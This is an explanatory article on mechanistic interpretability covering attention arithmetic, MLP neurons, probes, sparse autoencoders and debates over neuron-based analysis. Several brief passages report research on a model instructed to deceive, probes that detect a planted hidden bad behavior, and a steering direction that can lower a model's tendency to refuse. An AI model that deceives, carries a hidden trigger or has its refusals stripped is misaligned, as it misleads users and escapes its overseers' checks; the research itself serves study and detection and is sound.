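# How large language models form categories from tokens and move information with attention

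## Tokens, vectors and attention heads

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, and almost all such systems use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Engineers specify the architecture and the training procedure, but not what the finished network does with a given sentence. That depends on the network's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts in many small steps so that the network predicts real text better. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the trained parameters compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this field with behavioral testing, which treats the model as a black box and compares only inputs with outputs.

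Much of the field's work on language addresses two questions. When a model processes the word "bank", does anything inside it represent that this bank is the side of a river? And how does information from the clue, "river", reach "bank" from elsewhere in the text? To a first approximation, the transformer has a separate kind of component for each job. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information between places in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers as mainly transforming what has arrived. The arithmetic of both is simple enough to do by hand for a three-word phrase.

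### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A token's position is its place in the text. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive tool that runs the small 2019 model GPT-2 in a web browser, shows "Data visualization empowers" split into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Most tokenizers keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces, as Halverson explains in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

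Tokenizers do not always split text where a reader would. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that tokenizers usually include the space before a word in its token. The name "Ralph" is then one token after a space, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where no space precedes it. The researchers found components in small models that partly specialize in handling such splits. After an "R", these components use an earlier " Ralph" to raise the probability that "alph" comes next. Some of a language model's computation therefore compensates for how the tokenizer splits text.

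Each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied) has its own learned vector, called its embedding. An embedding contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Halverson compares it to a dictionary entry that lists every sense of a word. "Bank" starts with the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or a vault. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens, because the attention step described below would otherwise ignore it. The original design adds a position-dependent vector to each embedding, while many newer models build position into the attention step.

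A model with embeddings alone would have to predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues consider this case as a transformer with no layers, which turns each token into a vector and the vector directly into a prediction. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It could not distinguish the two meanings of "bank", because the word "river" cannot affect the prediction made at "bank".

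### The residual stream

Everything beyond such pair statistics comes from the layers. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model, has 96. Each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and neither replaces the vector it receives. Both compute something from it and add the result:

vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The model keeps one for every position, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes into it stays available to every later layer, unless some component cancels it by writing its negative. Layer 20 can therefore be the first to use a property computed in layer 3.

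Finally, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. It scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of that vector with a learned vector for the token, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. Each score is called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the model repeats the whole procedure on the text with that token added.

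The final vector is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so each next-token score splits into separate contributions, one from the embedding and one from every component that added to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition, which researchers routinely use to find which parts of a model raised the score of a given word. Because models rescale the vectors before each layer uses them, the split is exact only if the scale is held fixed for the given input. The decomposition also counts only a component's direct contribution, and misses any effect it has by changing the inputs of later components.

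Individual numbers in the stream usually have no meaning on their own, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers instead look for features, which in the simplest picture are directions in the vector space that represent properties of the text. The dot product of the stream with a feature's direction measures how strongly that property is present. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation. Many properties behave like directions, so one can measure and add them with simple arithmetic, but others lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. Models also seem to store more features than their vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the directions overlap.

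### Attention: where a head attends and what it copies

Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently.

A head computes three short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, from the residual stream by multiplying it with learned matrices. The query comes from the position where the head will write its result. Every position that the head can draw on supplies a key and a value. The attention score between position i and position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d, which keeps scores from growing merely because the vectors are long:

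score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all permitted positions m

The weights are positive and add up to one. Finally, the head averages the values using these weights, maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream with one more matrix, and adds it at position i. Most papers write the weighting and averaging as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions.

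Position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero. Without the mask, the model could learn to predict the next token by copying it.

Plain-language accounts tend to describe attention as a judgment of relevance. For example, Türkoğlu (2026) writes in *Large Language Models* that the model scores how relevant other tokens are and gives more weight to those with higher scores. That description is fair if "relevance" means only a large dot product between two learned vectors. The model has no separate faculty for weighing the importance of words, and what counts as a match differs from head to head. One head may match pronouns with names, and another may match any token with the one just before it.

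Elhage and colleagues regrouped the matrices in this formula to split each head into two circuits. The query and key matrices always act together as the QK circuit, which alone determines the attention weights, and so where the head attends. The value and output matrices always act together as the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If we run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen, each head is a linear map on the second run. Doubling the input vector at a position then doubles what the head copies from it.

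The separation between the QK and OV circuits causes an error in small models. In transformers with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete phrases such as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At "in" or "at", the QK circuit attends back to "keep". The OV circuit, given "keep", raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Nothing in the head connects the word it attends from with the word it promotes, so the same head also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". A plot of the attention weights would not reveal this error, because it shows only what the QK circuit does.

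### An MLP neuron as a detector

An MLP layer works on one position at a time, with the same parameters at each. It consists of neurons, typically about four for every dimension of the residual stream, and each neuron does two things. It measures how far the vector at its position points along a learned input direction, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the excess:

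activation = max(0, input direction · x − threshold)

added to the stream = activation × output vector

A neuron is thus a detector with a fixed response. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to an earlier interpretation of MLP layers as a kind of memory, in which the input direction is a pattern to match and the output vector is what the layer retrieves when the pattern occurs. The original design has a hard cut-off at zero, but Llama 3 and other recent models use a gated version that multiplies two learned measurements and has a soft threshold, so whether a neuron fires is a matter of degree.

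The threshold lets a neuron turn a graded quantity into something close to a yes or a no, whereas attention, with the weights frozen, only blends and copies what is already in the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had made far less progress in understanding them than attention heads.

### "The river bank" in numbers

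In this example, a single head with vectors of two numbers is at the position of "bank" in the phrase "the river bank". The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is real. The query at "bank" is (2, 0). Each of the three positions supplies a key, and only the key at "river" has a nonzero value, 1, in a direction we can label "water".

| | the | river | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
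| Query · key | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Attention score (divided by √2) | 0 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Exponential of the score | 1 | 16.92 | 2.03 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Value on the "water" axis | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied to "bank" | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

Because the query's second number is zero, only the first number in each key affects the raw match. The raw match for "river" is four times that for "bank", and softmax increases the ratio to more than eight to one in the weights. The head adds 0.85 on the water axis to the residual stream at "bank".

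Suppose a neuron in the next MLP layer has the water axis as its input direction and a threshold of 0.5. Its activation is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, so it adds 0.35 times its output vector. If that output vector has a dot product of 2 with the vector for the token "flooded", the score of "flooded" as the next word rises by 0.7, which roughly doubles its odds against any word whose score has not changed. In "the savings bank", no token has a component on the water axis, so the neuron's sum is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and its activation is zero.

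Small changes to the example show how attention differs from a reader's understanding. In "the bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank", so the mask blocks it and the water axis at "bank" stays at zero. Only later positions can combine the two words. Length also matters, because attention weights must add up to a fixed total. Adding ten more tokens in front of the original phrase, each with a score of 0, lowers the weight on "river" from 0.85 to 0.56, even though the two words match as well as before. The neuron then barely fires, at 0.06. Trained models are less fragile because they have many heads and learn sharper matches.

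Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for such a head in real models. They used Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from training, and a set of ambiguous English nouns whose sense depends on the word just before, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 placed an average attention weight of 0.76 on the disambiguating word. Its attention grew during training roughly in step with the model's ability to separate the senses, and switching off the candidate heads made that ability worse, most clearly in the smallest model. The small model's heads did not match the toy example perfectly. They were far less dependable than several heads in a model with 410 million parameters when the experimenters inserted a filler such as "kind of" before the noun or changed the disambiguating word's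 part of speech. Part of what the small model had learned was probably closer to "attend to the preceding word" than to "find the disambiguating word".

Rivière and Trott measured disambiguation on the vectors themselves, by checking how well the distance between the two "lamb" vectors predicts human ratings of how related the two meanings are. Their ablation therefore shows where the distinction comes from, but not what later layers do with it. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes a later study by Rivière and others of three models, from GPT-2 Small to one with 32 billion parameters. In these models, the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together again, while the models' predictions for the next word kept diverging. Inspecting only the last layers would therefore suggest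 that the models hardly separate the senses.

*ICA Lens* (2026) splits the vectors of GPT-2 Small into components and follows four uses of "bank" in one paragraph, two financial and two about rivers. All four start from the same mixture, in which a mortgage component is prominent, and diverge over the layers as the model incorporates context. The paper interprets what it finds for the river uses as a set of factors that describe the scene, and warns against treating it as a single river-bank feature.

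### When a property counts as an internal classification

The neuron's firing at 0.35 is a small classification. It separates occurrences of "bank" with enough water nearby from those without, and the next-word scores change accordingly. From here on, an *internal classification* means a property of the text that one can read from a model's vectors and that later parts of the model demonstrably use. This is close to Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature, whose activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The property need not be in a single neuron or have a name.

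Researchers usually test the first half with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's vectors. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which defines an internal "world model" using the same idea, restricts the map from vectors to property to a predefined set of simple functions. Without that restriction the claim would be trivial, because a powerful enough classifier can compute the property itself from information the model never combined. Researchers often train a second probe on random labels as a check. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success reflects its own capacity more than anything in the model.

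Even a perfect probe can show only that the vectors encode a property, not that the model uses it. In the toy example, a probe that reads the water axis at "bank" finds 0.85 in "the river bank" and 0 in the other phrase, and is always right. If the neuron's threshold were raised from 0.5 to 0.9, the probe would be just as accurate, so reading the vectors could not distinguish the new model from the old one. But the neuron would no longer fire on "the river bank", and if nothing else in the model read the water axis, the model's predictions would be the same as without the property.

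To tell them apart one has to change something inside and see what follows. Researchers do this in several ways:

- Ablation removes a component or a feature. With the water axis set to zero, the first model loses its boost to "flooded" and the second loses nothing.
- Activation patching copies a vector from a run on one text into a run on another. If the vector at "bank" from "the river bank" goes into the run on "the savings bank", the first model's neuron fires at 0.35. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the method with a patched MLP output that flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France".
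- Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction. Researchers often obtain the direction by subtracting the average vector for one kind of text from the average for another. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a direction found in this way, from requests that a model refuses and requests that it grants, can strongly raise or lower its tendency to refuse.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can read from a model's vectors with what the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, to deceive while labelling factual statements True or False. They broke its vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of features from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely they line up with an existing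 truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True-or-False score is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally large set of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did.

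Some of that contrast follows from the design, since the shared features had to score well on sensitivity to be included. The contrast also narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The comparison with random features is more reliable, and so is the finding that alignment with an accurate probe is a poor guide to which features drive the answer.

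Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer. A position can therefore affect the answer even when a probe fails there, and a patch that changes the answer does not identify what information the vector carries.

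Reading a signal from a model's activations can be enough to build an alarm, even without knowing whether the model uses that signal. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes on models with a planted, hidden bad behavior, and the probes separated inputs that triggered the behavior from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

Interventions can also mislead. Setting a component's output to zero can push the model into a state that no real text produces, so many researchers substitute an average or the output from a related text. Other components sometimes compensate for the loss, and the same information may reach later layers by another route. An ablation that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores a property. Steering can make an unused property look used. In the altered toy model, where the threshold is 0.9 and the property is unused, adding a full 1.0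 on the water axis would make the neuron fire at 0.1. An experimenter might then conclude that the model uses the property, although the phrase alone never makes the neuron fire. The best evidence for the second half of the definition is that removing the property and inserting it at a natural strength have opposite effects, on texts that the researchers did not use to find it.

Even then, the name of the category is still a human guess. The neuron in the example responds to anything above 0.5 on the water axis. The label "river-bank detector" fits the phrases tried so far, but the neuron would also fire for a lender named River Bank, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the values 0.85 and 0.35.

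## Where a category is held: neurons and learned features

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, has a neuron in layer 28 that helps it name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that in both cases the neuron adds a vector that promotes the token "John". The neuron therefore has a single function when judged by its output, even though it activates on topics as different as hacking software and the New Testament.

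Much past work described neurons only by what makes them activate. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an explainer model to describe neurons and released its written descriptions of every neuron in this model. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. Its description of this neuron covers when the neuron activates and does not mention John.

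Reading a neuron's output takes some care, because Llama's neurons are gated. With x for the vector at the neuron's position and w for its output vector:

activation = SiLU(gate direction · x) × (input direction · x)

added to the stream = activation × w

SiLU is a soft threshold, close to zero for strongly negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. The gate therefore works like a switch, while the other measurement can have either sign. When the John neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds a multiple of −w. If the gate measured 2 and the other direction −1.5, the activation would be 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64. A list of the tokens that w promotes would omit "John", because w suppresses it. Gated neurons have two poles, one for each sign of the activation, and each needs its own description.

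This neuron's category is probably best labeled "the next word is John", which groups text by the word that follows rather than by topic. Earlier components must already have distinguished text about a Gospel from text about a cracking tool, and this neuron responds to both.

### Superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, if a model has two neurons and stores two features along directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

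Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple picture of how superposition could work. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Each neuron is then polysemantic, and only the combination has a meaning. Three neurons form only three pairs, so they gain nothing from such a code, but four form six pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

Features that share neurons can interfere with each other. Suppose a later component detects bread by adding up neurons 2 and 3. The sum is 2 when the text mentions bread and 1 when it mentions only a cat. When the text mentions a cat on a chair, the cat activates neuron 2 and the chair activates neuron 3, so the sum is again 2 even though the text doesn't mention bread. The code works only if few features are active at once.

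Wide vectors make this interference much less of a problem. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, so in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, one active feature disturbs the reading of another by about 1/64. If 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, their disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 10/64, or 0.16, which is small compared with the reading of 1 from a feature that is present. With 4,000 active features, the noise would be about as large as the signal. Most properties are absent from most sentences, so few features are active at once, and a model could plausibly store many more features than it has dimensions.

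If neurons work like this, studying them one at a time is nearly hopeless, because the things that happen to share a neuron reveal nothing about how the model sorts its input. Two early measurements from 2023, which Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, seemed to confirm this. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons a serious roadblock and proposed splitting groups of neurons into features instead.

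### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used to break Gemma's vectors into features. Researchers collect millions of vectors from one place in a language model and train the autoencoder on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a vector x, the autoencoder computes a list of feature activations f and then a reconstruction x̂:

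f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, which detects it, and W_dec has one column dᵢ for each feature, which is the direction the feature contributes. The list f is longer than x, often many times longer, but most of its entries should be zero. Training minimizes a loss with two parts, averaged over the collected vectors:

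loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the length of each column dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns, without making the activations any sparser. The network learns the features without a list of categories, and researchers name them afterwards from the texts that activate them.

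This objective introduces some reconstruction error. Suppose x consists of a single feature of strength a along a column of length 1. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9, because lowering f from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. If a is below 0.1, the best activation is zero and the feature disappears from the reconstruction. Later designs change the penalty or the threshold to reduce this shrinkage, but any method that allows only a few active features has to leave something out.

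### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure the loss, researchers put x̂ back into the language model in place of x and check how much worse it predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argued in 2024 that the damage was much larger than most papers suggested. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was equivalent to about a tenth of the compute, from an OpenAI dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

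Papers often reported a more favorable measure, called "loss recovered". Loss is the model's average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. A reply in the same discussion gives an example in which the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the autoencoder 3, and a model with its residual stream set to zero 13. The autoencoder has then recovered 10 of the 11 units that zeroing added, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe drop in ability. Another reply accepted the problem but suggested judging autoencoders more by how useful they are in practice.

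The missing part matters when researchers trace a computation through the features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that it enters the trace as an error term, which affects the answer but has no interpretation. They also list two problems with the features themselves. In feature splitting, one category breaks into several narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for French cities might not activate on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature already accounts for it, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not classify Paris as a French city.

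Even a better dictionary might not solve every problem. Bushnaq describes a hypothetical model with a thousand animal features in a space of only fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, and others use size, whether of an animal, a house or an economy. The vector for an elephant equals its animal feature and also equals a sum of its attributes. A dictionary that lists both at full strength would count the elephant twice, while one that lists only one makes the components that use the other hard to interpret. One critic replied that the attributes are then the true basic units, since the model cannot represent an elephant apart from them. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction still matters because parts of the model respond to it in particular. Both "elephant" and "large" would qualify as internal classifications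 under the definition used so far.

### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons avoid the reconstruction problem, because they are part of the model. Arora and colleagues compared them with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set everything else to its average activation. Their measure of success was

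faithfulness = (D with only the kept units − D with no units) / (D in the full model − D with no units)

where D is the score difference. About 200 neurons came close to a faithfulness of 1, as small a set as the autoencoder features needed.

Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. As in the residual stream, these coordinates have no special meaning. With the neurons' own activations, the sets were about 100 times smaller. The test used simple sentence templates and 40 held-out pairs for each of four tasks, so it concerns one narrow decision. In that decision, the distinction between singular and plural is spread over a couple of hundred neurons.

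Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a broader claim in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Its MLP layers consist of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This means that at any one position, the strongest few neurons carry most of the effect. Those neurons differ from token to token, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

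The percentage depends on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left another expert, which is active on every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all of these neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Nobody could read a list that long for a single word, even with a perfect label on every neuron. The 200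 neurons for subject-verb agreement are readable because they explain one choice between two verbs.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. For each neuron, they first traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, and grouped its firings into modes, each with its own role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions based on the results, and a judge model used each description for three tasks.

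| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate its activation token by token, where it fires strongly | The damage from switching the neuron off, and the most that could be restored | 73% of the restorable damage undone |
| Write a text that makes it fire | Its strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger than any found there |

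A description can easily pass the comparison with random text. If the river-bank neuron from the earlier example were described as "mentions of rivers", a judge could separate its texts from random ones almost perfectly and still be wrong about a savings bank beside a river. The simulation is more demanding, because the guessed activations replace the neuron's real ones inside the model and must have the same effect. It covers only strong firings, but according to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, where the descriptions are also most precise.

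### What neurons contribute, and how facts spread over them

Shone and Dunlap tested three older objections to studying neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One objection is that neurons are polysemantic, so they measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The John neuron fires in unrelated contexts but adds the same word in each, so it is not polysemantic by this measure. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. The count could therefore miss a second contribution that corresponds to no word.

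Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare categories found at different depths. Researchers had also worried that layers might use different codes, so that a direction meaning "John" in one layer would mean something else ten layers later.

They also found that facts seem to be spread over many neurons, and confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so one can still read the fact from them. A model can answer "John" without a dedicated "author of the fourth Gospel" neuron, and the neuron in layer 28 supplies only part of the answer.

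*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice. It selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. A trained classifier can combine evidence from the whole activation vector, so its advantage suggests that a category like "harmful text" is rarely held entirely in one neuron. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

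Steering a model toward a category by adding a direction at one strength is some evidence that the direction stands for that category, but it doesn't settle the question. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction always stood for one property, a larger multiple would only mean more of that property. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors that behave this way, so the results don't show how often this happens with a neuron firing at its usual strength.

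### Cammarata's hypothesis

Cammarata, who works with Tigges at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes furthest in defending neurons. Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026 as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, which came largely from an older image-recognition network called InceptionV1. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature in it that seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car as a combination that later neurons could decode. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. After the architecture was changed, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

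The essay attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's top texts would look arbitrary to someone who had not followed it through training. Superposition instead predicts that concepts share a neuron because they rarely interfere, not because they are related.

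Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The essay acknowledges that these estimates depend on judgment. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so the number of jobs depends on how weak a firing one counts and how broadly one defines a single job. inneratom-ai announced a labeling study to test the 90% figure. Until someone has done that with fixed criteria, the figure is best read as an expert's impression that most strong firings make sense.

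### Interference between weights

The connections between neurons might not have clear meanings even if every neuron did. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated how strongly each input token directly promotes each output token. The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

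This can happen because the model has too few parameters to set each connection between an input and an output token separately, so some connections come out large as a side effect of others. Its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million such pairs, but all the connections pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and the two matrices that define them hold only about 2.1 million numbers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had studied the effect in artificial models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and Turner and colleagues demonstrated it in one trained on real text.

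For each connection, Turner and colleagues measured how much it changes the output on real text and whether removing it makes predictions worse or better. The connection to "utions" changed the output about a thousand times less than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01. But when they expanded the whole model into connections between tokens, positions and learned features, they got about 331 million connections, and 47.6% of a random sample helped on average. Removing the interference therefore did not leave a small, readable model.

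This limits what one can conclude from a neuron's output vector. The link between the John neuron and the token "John" is also a dot product of two vectors, and even if that product is large, one still has to test the neuron's effect by ablating it on texts where "John" is the right answer. The result does not contradict the work on neurons, since the "utions" connection does not pass through any neuron.

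In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which fits both results. The stream needs compression much more because many layers share it. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write into 4,096 dimensions. Superposition in the neurons would create too much noise, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than it saved. This prediction rests more on theory and small models than on measurement. If it is right, neurons are a good place to look for the categories a model computes, but the residual stream, which carries the results between layers, still needs some kind of decomposition.

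### Easy texts and untrained networks

Neurons may also look cleaner than they are because researchers test them on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to the Goodfire work. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on familiar text may fail. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, system prompts, odd tokens known to cause strange behavior, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It reports no results on any of these, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions fail, but its objection does limit what the existing tests show. A "harmful request" neuron with 95% accuracy against random text may not fire on a request written to avoid detection.

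A more basic check is to run the same method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues list similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

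Features found in a random network can score well partly because the network still responds to its input. Each token has its own embedding, and a neuron with random weights will fire more on some tokens than on others. An autoencoder can find directions that separate "Paris" from "bread", and someone who reads the texts that most activate those directions can give them sensible names. The category exists in the text and in how the tokenizer splits it, but the network did not learn it. Applying the same labeling procedure to a random-weight network with the same architecture and text shows how much of a good score comes from these sources.

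An untrained copy of Llama would also have a neuron 2760 in layer 28, the counterpart of the John neuron. It would fire more on some texts than on others, its output vector would promote some tokens more than others, and switching it off would slightly change those tokens' scores. But the tokens it promoted would be the right continuation of the texts it fired on only by chance, so switching it off would not, on average, make the predictions worse.

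## What a heat map of attention shows and hides

A heat map of attention is a grid for one head and one text. Each row is a position that receives information, each column is a position it can attend to, and a darker cell means a larger attention weight. Some tools instead draw lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. For "the river bank", the head in the earlier example would give a row with a dark cell at "river" and pale cells at "the" and "bank".

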